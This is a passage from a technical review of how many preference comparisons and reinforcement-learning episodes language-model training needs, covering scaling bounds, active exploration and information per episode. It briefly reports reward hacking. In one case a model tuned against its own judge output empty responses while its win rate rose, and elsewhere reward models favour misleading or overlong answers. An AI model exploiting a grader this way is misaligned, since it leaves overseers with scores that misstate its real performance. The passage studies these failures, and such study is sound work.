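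Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a formula for the combined effect of data and optimisation. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the pool is relevant to any one prompt. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting model can't exceed

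σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit comes from two separate arguments, one about KL divergence and one about the data. With a KL divergence of K, a model can concentrate only so much probability on better responses, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the developer has no information about any others. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so even perfect use of the comparisons can gain no more than roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)). Noisy labels don't change this upper limit, but they reduce the gain a developer can actually achieve.

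With p set to an invented 0.001, the limit from the data rises as follows:

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain (in units of σ) | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.47 | |
| 100,000 | 3.26 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.90 | 0.64 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.45 | 0.55 |

A thousand times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 80%. If K is already the smaller of the two terms in the formula, extra comparisons change nothing until the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. When the data term is smaller, letting the model move further doesn't raise the limit without more comparisons, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K to about log(pM), so each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies raising K by about 2.3.

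The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives tested. This is good support for slow growth, but the comparisons all came from 1,000 prompts and a simulated judge. A developer who adds comparisons usually adds new prompts too, which may teach the reward model about subjects it had not covered.

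The square-root law of Zhu and colleagues, in which four times the data halves the error, implies much faster progress than the table shows because it rests on different assumptions. In the linear analysis, every comparison helps to estimate the same d weights, so what the reward model learns about one response applies to all the others, and the tuned model approaches a fixed best result. With independent rewards, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but there is always a rarer and better response left to find. Real preferences probably lie between these extremes.

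Very small preference sets can still shift style. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs to steer a model without changing its weights. The method breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features and records which ones are more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, taking the kind of prompt into account. While the model writes, the method weakens the features associated with rejected responses. It still worked with 250 preference pairs, and on the smallest model with 100. But the features it changed mostly concerned style and text organisation, which fits the early finding that style needs little data. The result doesn't show that 250 pairs would be enough for DPO, or for better reasoning.

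Wedgwood and colleagues also ran DPO on about 61,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and the results depended heavily on the test. DPO raised the score of Google's Gemma-2-9B on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 4.39 to 5.05, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 21.1 to 17.4. They didn't tune the DPO settings extensively, so better settings might have avoided the drop. Even so, tens of thousands of pairs did not guarantee a better score on both tests, which use automated judges to rate chat responses.

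### Does a more accurate reward model mean a better language model?

Developers often judge a preference dataset by the accuracy of the reward model trained on it, because this takes much less compute than tuning a language model. Gao and colleagues expected reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons to give equally good results under optimisation, whether the low loss came from more data or more parameters. They describe their evidence for this as weak. They took proxy reward models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, and measured the gold reward of the response each one scored highest out of 1,000.

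Average accuracy can hide a consistent bias. On news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A language model trained against this reward model is rewarded for writing longer summaries, and the tuned models did write longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that correcting for length reduced people's preference for the tuned models' summaries over human-written ones by about five percentage points but did not eliminate it.

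Even rare errors can be damaging. Bai and colleagues' reward model chose correctly in 86% of cases on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people had averaged 75%. Its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty, in which it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. These cases hardly affect the accuracy figure, but in reinforcement learning the language model generates its own responses and could learn to produce such answers much more often than they appear in the test.

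The benefit also depends on the model being tuned. Gao and colleagues optimised two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger one started from a higher gold reward and gained less, although gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. A preference set that greatly improves a small model may therefore do much less for a large one, even if the reward model is equally accurate.

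## Can better-chosen comparisons reduce the number needed?

In simulations, better-chosen comparisons can reduce the number needed. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut the number about tenfold, partly by changing which responses the simulated raters compared. Other studies have found smaller reductions or none, and it is uncertain how much of the tenfold reduction would remain with human raters.

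A developer can make each comparison more useful by comparing responses that the current model has just written, so that the labels cover the mistakes it makes now. The developer can also generate several responses to a prompt and label the pair whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty.

### Responses from the current model

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline tuning on four preference datasets, using the same loss, a relative of DPO, for both. The only difference was that the online version trained on responses it had just written, judged by a preference model fitted to the same dataset.

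At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online tuning generally gave better results. Its best results were also higher on all four datasets, though two of the differences were small. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline tuning but only one set for online tuning, so better settings are unlikely to explain online tuning's lead.

This is surprising because the online version received no new human judgements. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including that the online version trained on more varied or better responses, and found none convincing. Offline models became better at identifying the preferred response in a pair but wrote worse responses. Offline tuning improved when its training responses came from a model close to the starting one.

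A developer can therefore use more compute to get some of the benefit of on-policy training from comparisons it already has. Labelling the new responses should help further, because a reward model is most accurate on responses like those it was trained on. The experiments used older T5 models and did not equalise compute, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

### Pairs with an uncertain outcome

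Random sampling from the current model already produces some variety, which *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls passive exploration. Active methods look for comparisons that would correct the reward model's errors.

It isn't enough to choose pairs that the reward model puts at 50%. The reward model may lack the data to tell which response is better, or it may have good evidence that people are evenly divided. An ensemble can separate these cases. It consists of several reward models fitted to the same labels from different random starting weights, and they tend to disagree where the labels leave the answer open. Here are two invented pairs, with an ensemble of five:

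| Pair | Predicted chance that A wins | Average | Variance | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known toss-up | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Open question | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.26 bits |

The last column shows how much information a label provides about which ensemble member is right. A rule based only on the average would rate the two pairs as equally useful.

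In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used this kind of uncertainty to choose comparisons for a reward model, and reached high performance with far fewer of them. They found that the selection rule mattered a great deal. But they improved only the reward model and left the language model fixed.

### A tenfold saving with simulated raters

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari and colleagues updated both models as the labels came in. They started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through SFT but not RLHF, and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science.

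A reward model replaced the human raters. It was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. For each pair of responses, it scored both, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into each response's probability of winning, and drew the winner at random according to those probabilities. The same simulator measured the win rate, which is the average probability it assigned to the tuned model's response beating the starting model's on 1,000 separate prompts.

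Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent for labelling | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | the starting model | random | reward model first, then language model |
| Periodic RLHF | a new version every 25,600 comparisons | random | both retrained from the start each time |
| Online RLHF | the current model | random pair from 16 responses | small updates after every 64 comparisons |
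| Information-directed exploration | the current model | most uncertain pair from 16 responses | as in online RLHF, plus the ensemble |

One step of information-directed exploration works as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to one large reward model, predicts the winner of each pair. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the reward model's parameters.
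3. The simulator picks a winner in each selected pair, which produces 64 labels.
4. The algorithm updates the main reward model on these labels, then each member of the ensemble separately. Every member includes a random part that training never changes, which helps to keep the members' predictions apart where there are few labels.
5. The algorithm updates the language model, using the labelled pair and the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It then makes another update on 64 further prompts, for which the reward model supplies all the scores and nobody labels anything.

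One prompt about water in food asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label on that pair would provide very little information. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater has to decide which answer is right.

In step 5, the update raises or lowers the probability of a response in proportion to

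p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the other one in its pair, and ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If p is 0.7, the better response would get +0.2 and the worse one −0.2 without the nudge. With an invented ε of 0.05, they get +0.25 and −0.15. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a running average of its own recent weights.

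Without the nudge, online RLHF improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues could also prevent this by lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the model, but both remedies reduced performance.

All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration improved the most. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. At that point, periodic RLHF would still be using its starting model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model. This improved on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online method, probably because a reward model can use what it learns from each label to score many unlabelled responses.

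### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with one million comparisons would match offline RLHF with one billion. They fitted the win rate w of each method to

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. At n = a the win rate is 50%, so the tuned model is level with the starting model. The distance from a perfect win rate is 0.5(n/a)^(−b), and each tenfold increase in comparisons divides it by 10^b.

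Setting the two methods' win rates equal gives the number of offline comparisons that would match n comparisons with exploration:

n_offline = a_offline × (n/a_explore)^r, with r = b_explore/b_offline

The gain, n_offline/n, is therefore proportional to n^(r − 1). If both methods had the same exponent, r would be 1 and the gain would be constant. The stated gain is about 10 at 20,000 comparisons and about 1,000 at one million. It grows 100-fold while n grows 50-fold, so 50^(r − 1) = 100 and r is about 2.2.

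The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. Starting from a tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons, other ratios would give these gains at one million:

| Ratio of exponents, r | Gain at one million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.8 | 230 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.2 | 1,090 |
| 2.4 | 2,390 |

The offline curve would also have to keep its shape from 200,000 comparisons to one billion, 5,000 times as many. That is doubtful. The formula lets the win rate approach 100%, but no tuned model can score above 50% on a prompt that the starting model already answers as well as possible, so the real curves must level off lower. The gain would shrink if exploration levelled off first. If offline RLHF did, there might be no number of offline comparisons that could match exploration, and a ratio between the two would be meaningless.

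*Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, an article in the newsletter The Salt, similarly accepts the improvement within the simulator but treats the thousandfold figure with caution. That figure is a projection, while the tenfold gain was measured.

### What the simulator leaves out

The measured gain comes from one starting model and one simulator. The simulator is also an unusually convenient rater, because it applies a single set of preferences and makes its random choices by the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Human raters disagree and may be least consistent on the pairs that an exploration method selects. Asghari and colleagues argue that a simulator much larger than the tuned model makes choices complex enough for the results to carry over to people. That is a reasonable argument for a large simulator, but it doesn't address disagreement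 between raters.

Using the simulator both to label and to score is a more serious problem, because overoptimisation against the simulator would look like improvement. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example, in which Google's Gemma-2B was tuned with a reward model that both supplied the labels and measured the win rate. After 500 steps the tuned model returned an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts, yet its win rate had risen above 70%. Nothing suggests that the larger Gemma model failed like this, and the sample answers that Asghari and colleagues print are coherent. But their win rates alone can't show how much of the improvement people would notice.

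The experiment would also be hard to repeat. Asghari and colleagues developed all four algorithms by trial and error, and they say they did not intend to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

### Savings in other studies

Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on active exploration achieved two- to fivefold gains, using a much narrower range of prompts than they did.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, reduced the number of comparisons sevenfold by adapting the Swiss tournament used in chess, where each round pairs players with similar scores. Their version pairs the items whose predicted result is closest to even. They simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores and measured how well each method recovered the scores. The tournament method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing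 needed more than 17,500 to recover the scores better.

That saving may not transfer to language models, which the simulation did not include. At 2,500 comparisons, each of the 100 items takes part in 50 on average, so the method can learn which items are close. A language model constantly writes new responses, and a rater may see each one only once.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose the pairs before any labelling starts. The developer generates many responses to each prompt and then decides how to divide n labels among the possible pairs. Under their assumptions, and once n is large enough, a model tuned with DPO falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most

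(C/n) × tr(I Σ⁺)

where C is a constant and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I describes how much each possible change to the model affects its responses, Σ describes how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each change, and Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ over the changes that comparisons can detect. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for the average shortfall, whatever method learns from the labels. A cleverer training method therefore can't improve on DPO by more than a constant factor here.

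Suppose responses differ only in tone and accuracy, which matter equally. If 90% of the comparisons test tone and 10% test accuracy, the trace is 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or about 11.1. An even split gives 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4, so the same guarantee takes 36% as many comparisons.

In this analysis, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n however the comparisons are divided, as long as they cover all the relevant differences. Choosing pairs well reduces the number needed by a factor that doesn't grow with n, 2.8 in the example. The thousandfold projection requires that factor to keep growing. This could still happen, because Han and colleagues assume that the candidate responses already contain the differences that matter. Offline RLHF with a weak starting model may hardly ever produce the responses that a better model needs to learn about.

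The ideal division depends on the tuned model, which doesn't exist yet, so Han and colleagues calculated it from the starting model. They tested this method on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 160,800 comparisons that people had labelled for Anthropic. When they selected 50% or 60% of the comparisons this way, win rates were higher than with an arbitrary selection of the same size. This is useful evidence from human labels, although GPT-4.1 judged the results and the researchers collected no new comparisons.

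Researchers still disagree about which selection rule is best. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that some standard criteria from experimental design don't suit preference learning, and report better sample efficiency with their own two algorithms.

### The case for simple sampling

An online method may not need to seek out uncertain responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that compares one response from the current model with one from the reference model, refits its estimate of the reward, and adopts the best policy for that estimate. The method is greedy in that it gives no bonus to uncertain responses.

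The method works because the KL penalty keeps the model trying alternatives even when it currently estimates that they are worse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty makes each response at most exp(η) times as likely, and at least 1/exp(η) times as likely, as it was in the reference model. Here η is 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty, so a weaker penalty allows larger changes. With η = 1, a response that starts at 10% stays between 3.7% and 27%.

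Wu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over T comparisons grows no faster than

exp(η) × d × log(NT/δ)

where N is the number of reward functions under consideration, d measures how complex that set is, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. Methods that add a bonus for uncertainty have the same logarithmic growth in T, but they avoid the factor exp(η). That factor is only 2.7 when η is 1, but about 22,000 when η is 10.

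The proof does not rule out a tenfold saving from exploration, because it concerns the rate of growth and allows large constant factors. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which had six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling did slightly worse than the methods with a bonus. Exploration may matter more for language models, which have vastly more possible responses and are often trained with a weaker penalty.

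Oh and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence against active selection. They ran online DPO on models with up to seven billion parameters, using automated judges, and compared random and active selection of pairs under the same labelling budget. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection did better on all three models they tested. For Qwen3-1.7B, its win rate was 85%, against 66% for active selection. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection.

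However, the active method chose the prompts on which the model's responses varied most, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The model already predicts the outcome of those pairs confidently, so their labels would often be uninformative. The result is good evidence against this rule but weak evidence against choosing the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees. Active selection did help in one way, because it largely prevented the severe loss of general ability that Gemma-2B sometimes suffered with random pairs.

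### Human raters and the cost of online collection

A direct test with human raters would tune three copies of one model, the first on 200,000 offline comparisons, the second on 20,000 online comparisons of random pairs, and the third on 20,000 online comparisons of uncertain pairs. The second copy would show how much of the gain comes from using the current model's responses. Different raters, who did not know which model wrote each response, would then compare the finished models.

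The evaluation would take comparatively little work, since one or two thousand judgements would be enough to detect a small difference. Testing whether the gain grows would require results at several dataset sizes, ideally from more than one starting model.

Online collection is harder to organise than offline collection. Han and colleagues note that developers often assemble comparisons in batches before annotation because coordinating human labelling is expensive. An online method must wait for each batch of labels before choosing the next pairs. With 64 comparisons per batch, 20,000 comparisons take 313 rounds and one million take 15,625. If each round took an hour, the smaller run would last 13 days and the larger one about 21 months.

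Larger batches would shorten the schedule, but the model would learn from older responses. Asghari and colleagues report that periodic RLHF improves with shorter intervals between new versions, but shorter intervals require more retraining. Their online method avoids this retraining but still needs a steady supply of quick labels.

Generating 16 responses to find one good pair need not add much computation. According to the published description, information-directed exploration generates 32 responses per label, including those for the unlabelled prompts, while offline RLHF generates about four. To reach equal performance, information-directed exploration needs about 640,000 responses and 20,000 labels, while offline RLHF needs about 800,000 responses and 200,000 labels. Needing fewer labels helps most when the labels come from experts or take a long time to produce. Labels are already a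 small part of the cost for a developer who gets comparisons from a cheap AI judge, or by pairing a strong model's responses with a weak one's as in Olmo 3.

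## Why does reinforcement learning need so many episodes?

RLVR doesn't depend on scarce human labels, because a program can easily check an answer. Yet it uses far more attempts than preference tuning uses comparisons. The reinforcement learning runs described so far took between 90,000 and about two million episodes, while 162,000 comparisons was a lot for an early general assistant.

Reinforcement learning needs many episodes partly because a pass-or-fail reward contains very little information about a long attempt. The model also has to produce its own successes before training can reinforce them, and it takes many attempts to find out which parts of a success mattered. But some runs use far more episodes than the information in their rewards would seem to require, so the lack of information in each reward is only part of the explanation.

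### At most one bit per episode

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared the information in pretraining and reinforcement learning in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, October 2025). Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits when a model uses the frequency of each token, and to about three when it also uses the preceding text. Next-token training therefore provides roughly three bits per token for most of pretraining.

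A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, so such an episode provides less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an episode needs a million output tokens, which reduces the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token.

Episodes in the MiMo-V2.6-Pro run averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so a pass-or-fail reward would supply at most seven to nine millionths of a bit per token. A training step with 25,088 episodes used at least 2.7 billion tokens and would supply at most 25,088 bits, or about three kilobytes. Next-token training on 2.7 billion tokens could supply about a gigabyte, at three bits per token. Some of Xiaomi's rewards also reflected the quality of a solution, so the actual maximum for the run was somewhat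 higher.

The three-bit figure is rough. Ord checks it against GPT-4 by assuming a trillion parameters, about 30 bits of storage in each, and ten trillion training tokens. But a parameter probably can't hold that much. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines, cites evidence that networks store about two bits per parameter, which would leave only 0.2 bits per token. Even at 0.2 bits, next-token training would provide more than 20,000 times as much information per token as the pass-or-fail version of Xiaomi's run.

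### Rare successes

An episode supplies a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, a success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p). The average is the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 10%, a success carries 3.32 bits of information because it is surprising, while a failure carries only 0.15. The average, or entropy, is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that the slope of the entropy H(p) at success rate p is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at p = 0.5, where the entropy reaches its maximum of one bit.

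| Success rate | Bits per episode, at most | Average attempts to first success | Groups of 16 with no signal | Tokens per bit, for episodes of 130,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.01 | 85% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1.1 | 19% | 277,000 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | under 0.01% | 130,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 19% | 277,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 85% | 1.6 million |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 98% | 11 million |

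The model learns as little from problems it nearly always solves as from problems it nearly always fails. Ord points out that reliability could therefore take many episodes to achieve, because a developer who wants a success rate above 99% may have to train on tasks the model can already do.

Supervised training works much better than reinforcement learning when success is rare. In an essay on information per sample, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the two methods on a one-token answer. If the model has probability p of producing the correct answer, seeing that answer supplies −log₂ p bits, which increases as p falls. When p is 1%, that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times what a pass-or-fail attempt supplies. For the prompt "The sky is", supervised training raises the probability of "blue" immediately, while a model trained by reinforcement learning may have to try thousands of wrong words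 first.

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, its first success takes 1/p attempts on average, but the wait varies widely. At a success rate of 1%, there is still a 5% chance of having no success after 300 attempts. Longer tasks usually take more attempts because the model has to get every necessary step right. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will complete all ten about once in 1,024 attempts.

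*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) analyses a way around this problem, a curriculum that builds long solutions out of shorter blocks. In the paper's theoretical setting, ordinary RLVR needs a starting model with a reasonable chance of producing an entire correct sequence, while the curriculum needs only a reasonable chance on each block, which is an exponentially weaker requirement. In the ten-step example, the model would get a two-step block right one time in four. The approach presumably works only where developers can break the task into such blocks.

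### Groups with no signal

GRPO gets no reward signal from a group in which all the attempts pass or all fail. For a group of size G, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a success rate of 1%, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 lowers the chance that every attempt in a group fails from 85% to 53%. But each group then takes four times as much compute, and the success rate is still 1%.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, found that the number of groups in which every attempt passed kept rising during training. Fewer prompts in each batch then contributed to the update, so the update became noisier. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates that the fraction of groups without a signal should level off below 100%, because the model still solves some problems only part of the time.

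A lack of training signal doesn't fully explain why models improve slowly on hard problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps on which prompts contributed to training with groups of eight. The hardest prompts contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts classed as learnable and 5.26 for easy ones. But each of the 156 prompts analysed gave a signal in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them improved slowly even though they contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt.

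### Finding out which choices helped

Even when a group gives a signal, all the tokens of an episode usually share one advantage, so the reward doesn't show which steps led to it. This is the credit assignment problem. Morris and colleagues explain that repeated sampling helps because features that lead to success keep appearing with high rewards, so their effects accumulate, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

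Random variation in outcomes can take many episodes to average out. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two methods, one that succeeds 55% of the time and one that succeeds 45% of the time. After n episodes, the typical error in the measured difference is about 1/√n. With 100 episodes, that is 10 percentage points, as large as the difference. Reducing the error to five points takes 400 episodes. If the success rates differ by only two points, reducing the error to one point, half the difference, takes 10,000 episodes.

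The same episodes can test thousands of other choices at once, but some useless ones will look helpful by chance. If 1,000 choices have no effect, about 50 will still show a difference of at least twice the typical error. Training on a few episodes therefore reinforces many accidental habits along with the useful ones.

Rare successes make the updates noisier still. Patel says that when the success rate is low, most batches provide almost no information, and then there is a sudden spike. At a success rate of 1%, a batch of 256 episodes contains 2.6 successes on average, and 8% of such batches contain none. A batch of 25,088 episodes contains about 251 successes, and the number typically varies by only 6%. Developers can reduce the noise by using large batches or by taking smaller steps over more batches, but both require more episodes.

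Developers can assign credit more precisely when they can locate a mistake. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* describes simple rules that detect malformed tool calls and formatting errors within an episode. The tokens containing these errors get no credit if the attempt succeeds and extra blame if it fails. This works for mistakes that a rule can recognise, but most choices in a long solution are harder to judge individually.

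### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

The usual remedy for groups without a signal is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced. The system generates more groups than it needs, discards those in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* reports that training with this method reaches the same performance faster.

Dynamic sampling makes each update more useful, but the developer still has to generate the attempts that are discarded. At a success rate of 1%, it takes an average of 6.7 groups of 16, or 108 episodes, to find one group to keep. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore predicts each prompt's success rate before the model attempts it, and generates episodes only for prompts of intermediate difficulty. *Where Groups Split* (2026) also predicts which prompts will produce mixed results. Its method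 improved GRPO on mathematics and logic problems for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and also worked in combination with dynamic sampling.

Aiming for a 50% success rate may not always be best, even though it maximises entropy. *ReNCE* (2026) got better results by keeping only prompts on which at least half the attempts failed than by removing just the groups with no signal. It also permanently removed prompts once their success rate exceeded 80%. A model may learn more from a hard problem than from an easy one that provides the same number of bits. But *ReNCE* uses a different training objective from GRPO, so the best range of success rates may differ between methods.

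Filtering can't help with a problem the model never solves. A developer has to give the model easier problems first, improve it with other training, or find a way to reward partial success.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that use the model's uncertainty about each token to create different advantages, so that even groups with identical rewards produce an update. This makes some use of attempts that would otherwise be wasted, but it adds no evidence about which answers are right.

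### Richer rewards

Partial credit can let a reward carry more than one bit of information. A reward with m possible levels carries at most log₂ m bits. A coding task with ten tests has 11 possible totals, so it can supply up to about 3.5 bits. The actual amount will usually be lower because some totals are much more common than others. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

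The other difficulty is deciding what deserves partial credit. For office-style tasks, Xiaomi divides success into many yes-or-no criteria. It then examines attempts by models of different abilities and revises criteria that reject valid work or accept incomplete work. It also adds checks for unwanted changes to other files, and tests the criteria with answers that look correct but don't do the task. Patel suggests rewarding good reasoning in attempts that end in a wrong answer, but says DeepSeek's R1 report explains why such rewards have been hard to develop.

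For some tasks that the model often passes, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two quality scores, one for the solution and one for how the agent worked. This ranks the successful attempts, so the model can still learn from a group in which every attempt passes.

For most of its other coding tasks, Xiaomi has a grading agent compare the attempts within a mixed group. Suppose two of four attempts pass, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5. If the grader gives these two quality factors of 1 and 0.5, Xiaomi's formula changes their advantages to about +0.67 and +0.33 before some final adjustments. The total stays the same, but the better solution gets more of it.

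If eight of 16 attempts pass, ranking those eight could nearly double the information from the group. The 16 pass-or-fail results carry at most 16 bits. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight attempts without ties, so the ranking carries up to 15.3 more. But those extra bits describe the grader's judgements, which may be wrong, and training still applies the adjusted advantage to every token in the attempt.

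Xiaomi compared runs of its smaller Flash model with and without this ranking. Without it, the attempts quickly grew longer, more of them reached the length limit, and further improvement became difficult. With it, the pass rate continued to rise through step 52. The ranking may have helped mainly by discouraging unnecessary changes, rather than by providing more information in general.

### Why a small change can take many episodes

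Reinforcement learning episodes seem to give the model very little to store. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, comparing LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning. Even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest ordinary LoRA, matched full fine-tuning to within the experiment's noise. They found similar results with a Qwen3 model on a larger, harder set of problems. In SFT, by contrast, small adapters fell behind as training continued, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

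They had expected this from an information argument. A basic reinforcement learning update has the form

update = (gradient of the attempt's log-probability) × advantage

The gradient depends on the model and the attempt it has just made, so only the advantage depends on what the developer rewards. However large the model is, the update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does, which is about one bit per episode for a simple pass-or-fail reward.

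One Thinking Machines run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or 320,000 episodes, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information. The rank-1 adapter had three million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly on a base model, used about 5.3 million episodes, which provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce the result.

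This helps explain why reinforcement learning can need many episodes even though a small amount of data can adapt a base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only 4,358 bits to adapt a base model to grade-school mathematics. If all those bits had to come from pass-or-fail rewards, training would need at least 4,358 episodes at a 50% success rate, about 9,300 at 10% and about 54,000 at 1%.

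That calculation is an illustration and doesn't set a bound on the number of episodes. Some of the 4,358 bits are ordinary program code that the model wouldn't have to learn. Many different changes to the model might also work equally well, in which case training needs only enough information to find one of them. But rewards often repeat information from earlier ones, so the actual number could be much higher.

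A solution can also be short and still take a long time to find. Finding one number out of a million takes 20 yes-or-no questions if each question rules out half of the remaining numbers. Guessing the numbers one at a time takes about half a million guesses on average. Reinforcement learning usually falls between the two, because the pretrained model already favours sensible attempts, but those attempts don't always rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

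In *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Bridgewater AIA Labs tested how small the change from RLVR can be. It first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model without limiting the size of the change. It then taught a copy to imitate the trained model by adjusting only a small adapter, and compressed the adapter to a few kilobytes. The compressed versions kept much of the improvement on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

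Training the small adapter directly with RLVR lowered the accuracy that Bridgewater could guarantee by about 15% on average. Bridgewater attributes this to sparse rewards. Imitating a trained model provides feedback on every token, which makes a compact change easier to learn once reinforcement learning has found a good one. The datasets contained between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts, but that doesn't show how many were necessary, because more prompts also strengthen Bridgewater's guarantee.

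Extrapolation may be able to replace some later episodes. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that weights changed along nearly a straight line during several RLVR runs. Extending that line from an early part of training produced models that matched the fully trained ones on a mathematics test, or came within about a point of them, with as little as 15% of the training. The later episodes in those runs seem mainly to have moved the weights further in the same direction. It is unclear whether extrapolation would work for a long run on many kinds of task.

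### The limits of counting bits

Ord warns that his ceilings don't measure how much a model learns, since a method with more information available may still use it badly. Reinforcement learning can operate far below its ceiling. Morris and colleagues used 90,000 episodes, which could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, to train 13 numbers that take up 208 bits.

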